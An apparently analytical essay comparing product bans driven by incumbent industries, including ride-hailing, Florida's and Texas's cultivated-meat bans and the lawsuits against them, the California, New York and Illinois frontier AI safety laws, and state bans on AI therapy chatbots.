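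Anderson and Davis, in *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities* (2021), argued that launch dates are a poor measure of how much people use ride-hailing. With launch dates alone, they found no consistent effect on traffic deaths. They then used Uber's monthly records of rides in each neighbourhood and estimated that ride-hailing had reduced traffic deaths by 4%, and alcohol-related ones by 6.1%. Their measure is much more precise, so this result probably deserves more weight than those based on launch dates, although other researchers can't easily check it without Uber's data. None of this evidence existed when most cities had to decide whether to allow ride-hailing, so officials who worried about road safety in 2014 weren't necessarily using safety as an excuse.

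The benefits to passengers were large. Cohen and colleagues (2016) used people's responses to UberX's changing prices to estimate how much more they would have been willing to pay than they did. Paik and colleagues give the result as almost $7 billion a year in the United States, about six times the revenue that Uber kept. The estimate doesn't subtract congestion costs or taxi owners' losses, and one of the researchers who made it worked for Uber. But even if it were several times too high, a complete ban would have cost passengers a great deal.

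Berger, Chen and Frey found in *Drivers of Disruption?* (2018) that as Uber spread across American cities, the earnings of drivers employed by conventional taxi services fell by roughly 10% relative to those in cities it hadn't reached. They found no fall in the number of such jobs. The lost income was a real harm to drivers, but excluding a competitor to prevent it is protectionism. Cities had stronger grounds for rules on insurance, background checks and driving hours, which could protect the public without keeping ride-hailing out.

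### Many users before the vote, or almost none

Uber could attract many users before governments acted because its drivers already had cars and it needed little more than an app. Cultivated meat producers needed costly facilities and federal clearance first, which gave states time to act before many people had tried the product. The contrast fits Peltzman's model, in which popular products are harder to ban.

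However, having many users doesn't automatically protect a product. Many people bought margarine, but they had no easy way to organise, and the restrictions lasted for decades. Uber could contact all its customers at once and tell them whom to email. Sweden's treatment of UberPop and New York's cap suggest that a large user base is more likely to prevent a complete ban than other restrictions.

Texas shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a product's users from the strength of its opponents. In 2017 its legislature overrode cities to help ride-hailing companies, and in 2025 it banned cultivated meat. Ride-hailing had far more customers, but it also had weaker opponents, since taxi companies, unlike cattle raisers, were not well organised in the state capital. Tesla had both willing customers and strong opponents. Many states gave it a partial exemption from their bans on direct sales,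 while Texas kept its ban. The strength of incumbents at state level therefore seems to matter even when a product is popular, and robotaxis may provide another test.

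## How courts test laws accused of protectionism

A company that loses in the legislature can still challenge a ban in court, as UPSIDE and Wildtype are doing in Florida and Texas. It can argue that the ban discriminates against other states, that federal law overrides it, or that shielding an industry from competition isn't a legitimate reason for a law. A protectionist motive supports only some of these arguments, so a court may uphold a ban even if its sponsors openly wanted to protect an industry.

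### Burdens on trade between states

Under the dormant Commerce Clause, a challenger has the best chance of winning if it can show that a law discriminates against interstate commerce in favour of local businesses. The state then has to prove that the law serves a legitimate local purpose and that no non-discriminatory rule would serve that purpose. States rarely succeed, but Maine did in *Maine v. Taylor* (1986), when it defended a ban on importing live baitfish with evidence that the fish could carry parasites and that nobody had a satisfactory way to inspect shipments for them.

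A law can discriminate against out-of-state businesses without mentioning where anyone is based. North Carolina once required closed containers of apples to show the federal grade or no grade at all. Washington State's growers had built a reputation on their state's stricter grades, and the rule took away that advantage without hurting local growers. North Carolina said it wanted to prevent deception and confusion. The Supreme Court struck down the rule in *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission* (1977), and noted that the state's agriculture commissioner had said local growers wanted it.

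If a law doesn't discriminate, the challenger has to rely on a balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). The challenger must show that the law's burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits, which usually requires evidence about costs. In *Pike*, Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state rather than at its plant in nearby California. The Court found it excessive to make the grower spend about $200,000 on a new packing plant mainly so that the boxes would carry Arizona's name.

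*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made it harder for challengers to win under the balancing test. The case concerned Proposition 12, a voter-approved California law that bans the sale of pork from the offspring of tightly confined sows, wherever the farm is. Californians eat roughly 13% of the country's pork, but the state produces very little of it, so most of the cost falls on farmers elsewhere. The producers conceded that the law didn't discriminate. They argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states, but all nine justices rejected that rule.

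The justices disagreed about the balancing test, and the producers lost five to four. Three of the five justices in the majority said that judges have no way to weigh farmers' money against voters' moral objections to cruelty. Four of the five, including two of those three, thought the producers hadn't even alleged a substantial burden. The test survived because six of the nine justices were willing to keep using it. The Cattle Site's *From ballot box to Supreme Court* suggests that the divided ruling could reshape interstate commerce law. Lawsuits over Proposition 12 have continued, and Neeley (2026), in *Prop 12 lawsuit survives key ruling*, reports that a federal court dismissed most of a challenge by Triumph Foods, a Missouri pork company, but let part of it go on.

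### How an equal ban can discriminate

UPSIDE sued Florida in August 2024 over the state's ban on cultivated meat. The ban applies to every maker, wherever it is based, so its wording is neutral. But the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that represents UPSIDE, points out that Florida has no cultivated meat makers. Comparing cultivated meat companies with each other would therefore reveal no discrimination against out-of-state firms. UPSIDE asked the court to instead compare cultivated meat, all of it from other states, with the conventional meat that Florida's ranchers sell.

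In April 2025 Chief Judge Mark Walker accepted this as a plausible claim. *Order on Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida, 2025) cites a 1994 Supreme Court ruling against a Massachusetts milk scheme that protected local dairy farmers from a projected loss of market share. That precedent matters for early bans like Florida's because it means a law can count as protectionist before the competition arrives.

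Florida relied on *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that stopped oil refiners from running petrol stations, even though all the refiners were based in other states. Walker replied that petrol had kept flowing into Maryland, and that Maryland had restricted a type of business rather than a product. Bans on direct car sales look much more like Maryland's law than Florida's, and the Fifth Circuit relied on *Exxon* in 2001 when it upheld the Texas ban against a challenge by Ford.

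Florida also cited rulings upholding California's ban on foie gras from force-fed birds and an Illinois ban on slaughtering horses for human consumption. Walker thought those cases were different because no local producer stood to gain from either ban (Illinois, for example, had no imitation horsemeat industry).

UPSIDE's claim could still fail at trial. The ban protects out-of-state ranchers who sell meat to Floridians as well as Florida's own ranchers, so the state can argue that it favoured an industry rather than a location. Walker also left open whether cultivated and conventional meat compete at all. UPSIDE has almost no sales, so it may struggle to prove that it threatens the sales of conventional producers, although the officials who promised to save Florida's beef evidently saw cultivated meat as a threat.

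The argument would be weaker in a state with its own cultivated meat companies. The one start-up in Texas probably won't make much difference, because courts ask whether the excluded businesses are mostly from other states, not whether all of them are.

### Why a total ban can survive where a milder rule would fall

Express preemption depends much less on facts, and motive is irrelevant to it. The Poultry Products Inspection Act of 1957 has a clause on ingredients and another that bars states from adding to federal requirements on the premises, facilities and operations of inspected plants. UPSIDE relied on both clauses, arguing that Florida had in effect banned an ingredient (cultivated cells) and a method of production.

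Walker rejected both arguments. He reasoned that federal approval of UPSIDE's plant didn't oblige Florida to allow its product, just as a federal tax on gambling income doesn't oblige a state to allow gambling. He also held that only the federal government could sue to enforce the act.

On 23 March 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Florida, disagreed with Walker about who could sue but agreed that UPSIDE was unlikely to win. Brasher (2026), in *Upside Foods Inc v. Commissioner, Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services*, wrote for a unanimous panel that the facilities clause covers only state rules that bear directly on what happens at a plant. Florida's ban doesn't regulate how plants operate, though it might lead one to close. Cultivated chicken is also a product rather than an ingredient, since a recipe for fried chicken would list chicken, flour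 and oil, not "chicken cells", and the act doesn't stop states from banning products.

The strongest precedent for UPSIDE was *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). California had forbidden slaughterhouses to buy, process or sell animals that couldn't walk, and required them to kill such animals immediately. The Supreme Court held that federal meat law, which has a nearly identical facilities clause, overrode these rules for pigs. It struck down even the ban on sales, which can happen away from the slaughterhouse, because otherwise a state could impose any production rule by banning the sale of meat from plants that didn't follow it. Wildtype and UPSIDE rely on the same passage of the ruling in their Texas lawsuit.

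Brasher answered that California had allowed pork but regulated how slaughterhouses handled pigs, whereas Florida had banned the end product. Florida's law would have been more like California's if it had regulated how UPSIDE harvested cells, what its tanks were made of or how it disposed of waste. Florida can therefore ban cultivated chicken outright, but it probably couldn't require UPSIDE to use a safer tank. Simpson's *Lab-Grown Meat Meets the Supremacy Clause* calls the opinion a "roadmap" for state legislators, because a flat ban is more likely to survive than a rule about production.

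The reason for this odd result is that a plant selling nationally might face dozens of conflicting rules if every state could regulate its tanks, but it can obey a state's ban by not selling there. Still, the result rewards legislatures for choosing the more drastic option. A state sincerely worried about contamination would have good reason to want a rule about tanks, which would fit the harm much better than a ban.

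The distinction also depends on how the product is described. UPSIDE's chief executive testified that its chicken looks, cooks and tastes like an ordinary boneless cutlet. If the product is chicken, Florida allows the product but bans one way of making it, which is close to what California did with pork.

The Eleventh Circuit's ruling doesn't bind federal judges in Texas, who must follow the Fifth Circuit. In 2007, the Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas ban on horsemeat on similar grounds. Wildtype couldn't use the poultry argument in any case, because it sells salmon.

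### Is protecting an industry a legitimate purpose?

A local newcomer gets little help from the dormant Commerce Clause if the incumbents are also local. It can instead challenge the law under the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees due process and equal protection. For ordinary business rules, courts apply a very lenient standard called rational basis review. They uphold a law if it could conceivably serve a legitimate purpose, even one the legislature never had in mind, and the challenger has to rule out every such purpose. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether protecting an industry is a legitimate purpose in itself.

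Much of the disagreement comes from cases about coffins. Tennessee, Oklahoma and Louisiana allowed only licensed funeral directors to sell them. The Sixth Circuit struck down Tennessee's law in *Craigmiles v. Giles* (2002). Two years later, the Tenth Circuit upheld Oklahoma's law in *Powers v. Harris*. It held that a state may protect an industry from competition within its borders as long as it doesn't violate a specific constitutional provision or federal law.

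The Fifth Circuit agreed with the Sixth in *St. Joseph Abbey v. Castille* (2013), after monks who made wooden coffins challenged Louisiana's rule that only licensed funeral directors could sell them in the state. The state said it was protecting customers and public health. But Louisiana didn't require a coffin for burial and set no standards for making one, so the court couldn't see how the rule served either aim.

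In *Sensational Smiles v. Mullen* (2015), the Second Circuit upheld a Connecticut rule that only dentists could shine a whitening lamp at a customer's teeth. The court reasoned that the lamps might conceivably cause harm. Two of the three judges added that protecting dentists from competition would have been reason enough. The Supreme Court declined to review *Powers*, *St. Joseph Abbey* or *Sensational Smiles*.

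The disagreement often matters little in practice, because a state with a plausible safety reason will usually win in any of these courts. Even the Fifth Circuit rejected the carmaker Lucid's challenge to the Texas ban on direct sales, and the same judge wrote both that opinion and the earlier one in favour of the monks. Legislators who cite a health risk from cultivated meat, even a speculative one, would probably satisfy the Fifth Circuit's test too.

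### Where the meat lawsuits stand

Neither lawsuit appears to have produced a final decision on whether a ban is constitutional. In April 2025 Walker had to assume that UPSIDE's allegations were true, and considered only whether they described a violation. In March 2026 the Eleventh Circuit decided only that UPSIDE was not likely enough to win on preemption to justify suspending the ban during the lawsuit. But the court based its reasoning on the meaning of a statute rather than on disputed facts, so more evidence probably wouldn't change the answer.

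The commerce claim was not part of that appeal and remains before Walker's court, according to the National Agricultural Law Center. Christopherson (2025) reports that the court had scheduled a non-jury trial for 2026 but planned to move the date after ruling on any requests to decide the case without a trial. Florida officials have asked the judge to dismiss the remaining claim as vague and unsubstantiated, according to Keller and Heckman's *Florida Officials Urge Federal Judge to Dismiss Constitutional Challenge to Cultivated-Meat Ban*.

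In Texas, Judge Alan Albright ruled on 16 January 2026 that the commerce claim could proceed. The companies' lawyers called the ruling an early win (*Federal Judge Grants Early Win in Challenge to Texas Ban*, Institute for Justice, 2026), but Albright also refused to suspend the ban. The case then moved into discovery, in which each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath.

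The Texas ban expires in September 2027, and courts usually dismiss a challenge to a law that is no longer in force. A moratorium can therefore keep a product off the market for its full term without any judge ruling on whether the ban was lawful.

### What a lawsuit can reveal about motive

Discovery could produce better evidence of motive than anything in the public record. The companies might obtain officials' emails with cattle associations, or find out whether anyone in the state government assessed the health risk before the ban passed. Legislators can often withhold their communications by claiming legislative privilege. But both lawsuits are against officials who enforce the bans, including Florida's agriculture commissioner and the head of the Texas health department, and they have less protection.

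Judges are reluctant to investigate a legislature's motives. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court observed that one legislator's reasons for making a speech about a law may not be why many others voted for it. It also saw little point in striking down a law that the legislature could pass again if someone made a wiser speech about it. In 2015 the Court suggested that a discriminatory purpose alone doesn't violate the dormant Commerce Clause, which "regulates effects, not motives".

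Judge Walker of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida used the statements of Florida's officials to support the claim of a discriminatory effect, not to replace it. But he also refused to dismiss the claim just because the state had offered health and safety as an alternative explanation.

The outcome of a case is therefore weak evidence of why a law passed. Brasher acknowledged that Florida's policymakers had talked about the threat to the state's farmers, but this had no bearing on preemption. The Tenth Circuit upheld Oklahoma's coffin law even while assuming it was purely protectionist. A state can also lose because its law has a discriminatory effect that nobody intended. Testimony and findings about how well a rule fits the harm it is meant to prevent, such as those in the Louisiana coffin case, are more useful than knowing which side won.

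### Equal duties on AI developers

Suppose a state requires every developer of a frontier model to publish a safety plan and hire an auditor, wherever the developer is based. Most of the leading American developers are in California, so in almost any other state the cost would fall on outsiders. *Exxon* suggests that this burden alone doesn't amount to discrimination. A challenger would have to show that the law gives local businesses a competitive advantage, for example by exempting a local developer of similar size. Any fees local auditors earned from the law wouldn't be such an advantage, because auditors don't compete with the developers.

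A ban on AI systems that do the work of a local profession would be more vulnerable. It would keep out newcomers based mostly in other states and protect in-state incumbents, as Florida's meat ban allegedly does. The state could still win by proving that the danger was real and that no milder rule would deal with it.

Developers could also argue under *Pike* that they train one model for the whole country and can't cheaply make another for a single state. The pork producers made a similar argument about their supply chains and lost. Judges who can't weigh farmers' costs against cruelty to pigs would probably find it just as hard to weigh the cost of an audit against a small chance of catastrophe. A state would have a weaker defense if it regulated the out-of-state training of a model that nobody in the state used, because Proposition 12 applied only to pork sold in California.

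A law that imposes the same duty on everyone and has a plausible safety purpose should easily pass rational basis review. The greater legal threat to such a law is a federal statute that expressly overrides it, and much would depend on that statute's wording. The proposed Great American AI Act would leave state rules on using models in place. If courts read it as the Eleventh Circuit read the poultry act, a state might lose the power to require safety tests during training but keep the power to ban the finished product.

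## Frontier AI safety laws: what they require and who fought over them

Three states have put duties like these on developers of frontier models. California enacted its law in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. All three are milder than a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

### The bill that failed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. Before training, developers would have had to secure the model against theft, make sure they could shut it down completely, and write and follow a safety protocol. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. They could not have released it if an unreasonable risk of such harm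 remained.

Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model. A developer whose violation caused harm, or put the public in imminent danger, would have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the model's computing cost, or 30% for a repeat offence. For a model with a computing cost of $1 billion, the maximum would have been $100 million for a first offence and $300 million for a repeat.

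In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that promote it, while the legislator who introduces it is its author. *SB 1047*, by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists three sponsors, all advocacy groups: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action. Small AI companies, research groups and one large union, SEIU California, joined them in supporting the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of business associations against it.

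AI developers disagreed about California's AI safety bill. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI opposed it and wanted federal rules instead, while Elon Musk, who owned a rival developer, supported it but called the decision a "tough call". The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) also named Anthropic as a supporter, although the company later complained of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Several prominent Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill, but the Assembly passed it by 41 votes to 9.

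In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill targeted the largest and most expensive models, which could "give the public a false sense of security" if smaller, specialised ones turned out to be just as dangerous. He also pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were based in the state.

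### What the three laws require

Newsom then asked a group of experts to study the problem, and they reported in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, used some of their recommendations in a narrower bill, SB 53. It dropped the shutdown requirement, the restriction on release and the rules for cloud companies. Most of what remained required developers to disclose how they manage risk.

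New York and Illinois copied most of SB 53's definitions. The table compares the four texts. Its main sources for the enacted laws are the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's act.

| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
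|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Harm to prevent | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
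| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish; no release if an unreasonable risk remains | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
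| Whistleblower protection | All employees and contractors | Employees who handle safety risks | None | Employees who handle safety risks |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start date | Never took effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety plans and audits 1 January 2028 |

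(Dougherty reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough, but Davis Wright Tremaine finds no audit requirement there.)

The laws cover only catastrophes in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades its developer's or user's control, or acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it. They exclude harm from information that the public could easily find elsewhere.

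Suppose two companies each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. One had revenue of $600 million last year and the other $400 million. In California the larger company must publish a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework, and, whenever it releases a new model, a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment. Every three months it must also send the state a confidential summary of any risks from models it uses internally. The smaller company must report serious incidents, but for a new model it need only publish basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

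The laws get most of their force from requiring a company to follow its own safety plan. But the company decides what level of risk is acceptable, and it can weaken the plan later as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The duty to report incidents has a larger gap. If someone steals a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, the developer has to report the theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. By then the state may have lost its best chance to prevent further harm.

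### How the bills got weaker, and why OpenAI came round

SB 53 became milder as it moved through the legislature. To answer opponents' concerns, legislators removed an audit requirement due to start in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped whistleblower protections for contractors. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. According to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, one of the sponsors said the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments.

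The final bill had more than 50 registered supporters, including AI safety groups, children's advocates, the University of California and three labour organisations. Anthropic was the only leading AI developer among them. OpenAI, Google and Meta are listed on neither side, though companies often let their trade associations speak for them. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. The bill passed the Senate 37 to 0 and the Assembly 45 to 7, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025).

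New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was weakened in much the same way. Legislators passed it in June 2025 with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul proposed scaling it back after the technology industry lobbied against it, according to Ha's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (2025). Her stated reason was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, which they did in March 2026.

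The amendments to the RAISE Act cut the penalties by 90% and removed the whistleblower protections. They also replaced a threshold based on training cost with California's test of computing power and revenue. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) puts the original threshold at $100 million. New York kept its stricter rule on reporting deadlines.

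Illinois added the audit requirement that California had dropped, and this time OpenAI backed the bill. In April 2026, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a state Senate committee that the federal government was still well placed to lead on frontier safety, but that California, New York and Illinois could together create "a de facto national direction of travel". MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism". The House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it.

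OpenAI's position has changed, since it argued in 2024 that states shouldn't make such rules at all. But SB 315 is also much easier for a developer to accept than SB 1047. It lets a company release any model it likes, and it caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, however much the model cost to train. OpenAI may still object to a state law as strict as SB 1047.

TechNet remained sceptical of the Illinois bill. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told legislators in May that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, complained instead that the auditor mainly checks whether a company followed its own plan, so a company could pass and still release a dangerous model.

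### Do these laws protect anyone from AI?

The politicians behind these laws talked about catastrophes and about keeping the AI industry healthy. The Office of the Governor of California (2025), in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, said the law would "boost innovation and protect public safety". Mary Edly-Allen, the Senate sponsor of Illinois's SB 315, talked about acting "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" in a statement from Illinois Senate Democrats. These statements prove little on their own, but no remark about protecting a threatened occupation stands out in the record of these laws, whereas remarks about ranchers did in Texas.

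No industry or profession that AI threatens was a main sponsor of any of the California bills. Unions come closest, since AI could replace some of their members. SEIU California supported both SB 1047 and SB 53, and the California Federation of Labor Unions and an ironworkers' council supported SB 53. But unions were a small part of the coalition, and SB 53 gave them little. It plans a 14-member group to design a public computing cluster for researchers, with three seats reserved for labour organisations. Those seats give unions some say in how researchers use AI, but they don't restrict the use of AI in any job.

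Some business groups that might have wanted protection from AI opposed SB 1047, including the California Land Title Association, whose members check property records and insure buyers against errors in them. AI could probably do much of that work. The association may have expected its members to use AI rather than lose business to it, or it may have followed the Chamber of Commerce's lead.

What the rules cover also suggests that they aren't meant to protect jobs. A law meant to protect translators or accountants would restrict AI translation or accounting, whatever the size of the model. These laws let a model do both as long as its developer publishes a safety plan, and they don't count lost income as a catastrophe.

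The laws fit their stated purpose less well in other ways. The expert group advised against thresholds based on a developer's size because small companies can build powerful and risky models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. SB 53 uses a revenue threshold anyway. The group also emphasised independent evaluation, but SB 53 requires no audit. Both choices make the law weaker than the experts recommended, so any distortion from lobbying probably made it more lenient.

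The exemptions favour small developers and the lawful activities of the federal government, rather than incumbents that AI threatens. Critics of SB 1047 argued that it would entrench the largest AI companies, but their argument was about competition among AI companies, which are themselves the newcomers.

The evidence makes an incumbent-driven motive very unlikely. The laws also aren't bans, because any large developer can meet their conditions. They prohibit false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and Illinois can fine a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement. Florida, by contrast, bans the sale of cultivated meat regardless of what the company does.

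### The case against them

The critics' arguments were strongest against SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) compared the bill to making engine designers guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car with their engine. Somebody could take a model, train it further on weapons data its developer never used, and cause a disaster for which the developer might be liable. The problem is worse for developers who let anyone download and modify their models, because they can't monitor what people do next. Opponents feared that the bill would stop companies from releasing large models this way.

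The comparison overstates the bill, which required reasonable care rather than a guarantee. Still, opponents had a point in asking how a developer could know in advance what a court would consider reasonable. Engineers have long experience with engine failures, but nobody has comparable experience with how an AI model might help someone build a biological weapon. SB 53 avoids most of this problem by requiring developers to explain how they manage the risk rather than to meet a general standard of care.

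Critics also say that the harms are speculative. KQED quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng as asking whether start-ups should be hiring lawyers and auditors to guard against "purely hypothetical risks". The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued similarly that SB 53 would make companies spend time preparing for unlikely scenarios instead of dealing with demonstrable harms. Part of its letter was out of date, because it attacked a threshold of $100 million in computing costs that the final bill didn't contain.

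Supporters replied that the developers themselves had warned of these risks and that many eminent scientists took them seriously. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor in Illinois, argued that the harms were no longer theoretical. Didech cited a mass shooting inspired by AI, an AI-assisted attack on a water utility, and Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had considered too dangerous as a cyberweapon to release publicly. These examples show that AI can contribute to serious harm, but apparently neither attack came close to the scale of the catastrophes the law defines.

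Disclosure makes sense when people disagree about a risk. If the danger is small, the companies' own assessments should help show that at a fairly low cost. If it is large, the public will have some warning. SB 53 also requires the state to collect incident reports and review the law's definitions every year, while the Texas ban on cultivated meat included no such effort to learn more.

The cost to large developers is probably modest. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. That overlap also limits how much the law can improve safety. Its main benefit may be to stop companies from abandoning those practices under competitive pressure, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for supporting it. California's Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on enforcement and hire eight people. Illinois will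 charge its administrative costs to the large developers.

The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a company could face a $1 million fine for a paperwork error. The law sets $1 million as the maximum and ties the amount to the severity of the violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine is 0.2% of that revenue. A developer that expected to gain much more by breaking the rules might decide to pay the fine.

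The last major complaint is that the laws differ between states. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the three laws part of an emerging patchwork, while MultiState describes their definitions and requirements as nearly identical. Both descriptions are reasonable. A developer must deal with three agencies and renew its disclosure statement every year in Illinois but every two years in New York. Yet it can comply with all three laws by following the strictest rule on each point. For example, if it reports every incident within 72 hours, it also meets California's 15-day deadline.

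Complying with the state laws could become harder, because New York's new oversight office can add reporting requirements and other states may write laws that do conflict. As a partial solution, all three states can accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of some or all of their own rules, though Illinois will do so only if that standard also requires independent audits. Developers would still prefer a single federal law, and the Trump administration has opposed state regulation of AI developers more generally.

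### SB 53's first year

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but there is little evidence yet of how well it works. California's first official summaries of incident and whistleblower reports are due by 1 January 2027. If they show few incidents, it will be hard to tell whether frontier models were fairly safe or whether few events met the law's narrow definition.

Opponents had warned that regulation could drive AI development out of California, and the best evidence on this so far is indirect. Within about five months of SB 53 taking effect, both OpenAI and Anthropic were supporting an Illinois law that had the same core duties and also required an audit. They would be unlikely to do that if complying with California's law had been ruinous. But both are rich companies with safety teams, so their support is weaker evidence of how the law affects a developer that has only just crossed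 the revenue threshold.

### Outright bans

No state appears to have passed a law that prohibits the development of frontier models. MultiState finds that only a handful of the thousands of AI bills each session address catastrophic risks, and the ones that pass rely largely on transparency and reports of safety tests. Of the four bills compared here, SB 1047 came closest to a ban. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, though they could have made the model safer and then released it.

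Governments have been more willing to ban particular uses of AI. The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people, began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Minnesota had already banned nudification technology in what MultiState calls a first-of-its-kind law.

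Bans on nudification apps target a new product, but they don't look incumbent-driven, because no established industry loses customers to the apps. The apps cause harm when used as intended, and a labelling rule wouldn't help the person in the picture. A ban therefore suits the harm and sacrifices little of value, whereas a ban on frontier models would also stop people from using them for medicine, programming and everything else.

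According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU added the ban to its AI Act through an amendment that also gave many other AI companies more time to comply, postponing the act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

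## AI laws backed by professions, unions and residents

Occupations that AI threatens had little to do with the frontier AI safety laws, but they have had much more influence over laws that restrict AI in a particular job. Therapists have been especially successful. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Tennessee probably doesn't belong on that list. According to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026), its law only forbids developing or deploying AI that claims to be a qualified mental health professional, which is closer to a labelling rule than a ban.

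### What the therapy laws forbid

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* bars anyone but a licensed professional from providing, advertising or offering therapy, including through internet-based AI. It took effect on 1 August 2025 and carries penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Professionals may still use AI for billing, scheduling and notes, and to draft treatment plans that they review and approve. They may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions, even under supervision. A psychologist therefore can't have a patient practise coping exercises with a chatbot between appointments, even if the psychologist reads every message.

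The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) prohibits companies from offering AI that is "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. The maximum penalty is $15,000 per violation. A general-purpose chatbot that people confide in seems to fall outside the ban, as long as the company doesn't present it as a therapist.

Maine's LD 2082, which the governor signed in April 2026, also bans therapy apps that operate without a licensed professional, but it is more flexible about what professionals may do. The law firm Orrick lists exceptions for approved research projects and for tools that federal health agencies have authorised.

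### The social workers' campaign

The National Association of Social Workers (NASW) promoted the laws in Illinois and Nevada, and Kyle Hillman spoke for its chapters in both states. NASW Illinois' *Protect the Future of Mental Health*, an appeal to members, cited the suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had confided in a chatbot and warned that without the law "the integrity of our profession will be at risk". When the governor signed the bill, NASW-IL (2025) called it a win for the profession as well as for clients. *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), from the state's professional regulator, IDFPR, was blunter, promising to protect patients while "also protecting the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers".

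The social workers' association NASW-NV called the Nevada law "A Profession-Led Victory" in *AI regulation in Nevada* and thanked members for their dues and for help with drafting. Olson would expect this, since social workers already had an association and didn't need to start one to fight AI. AI therapy companies were much less visible. The Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Education* (2025) show that the association's lobbyist, Tessyn Opferman, presented the bill and nobody testified against it. TechNet, the technology industry group, had asked only for changes to definitions, which the association accepted. The Illinois bill passed both chambers unanimously, and Nevada's passed the state Assembly 42 to 0.

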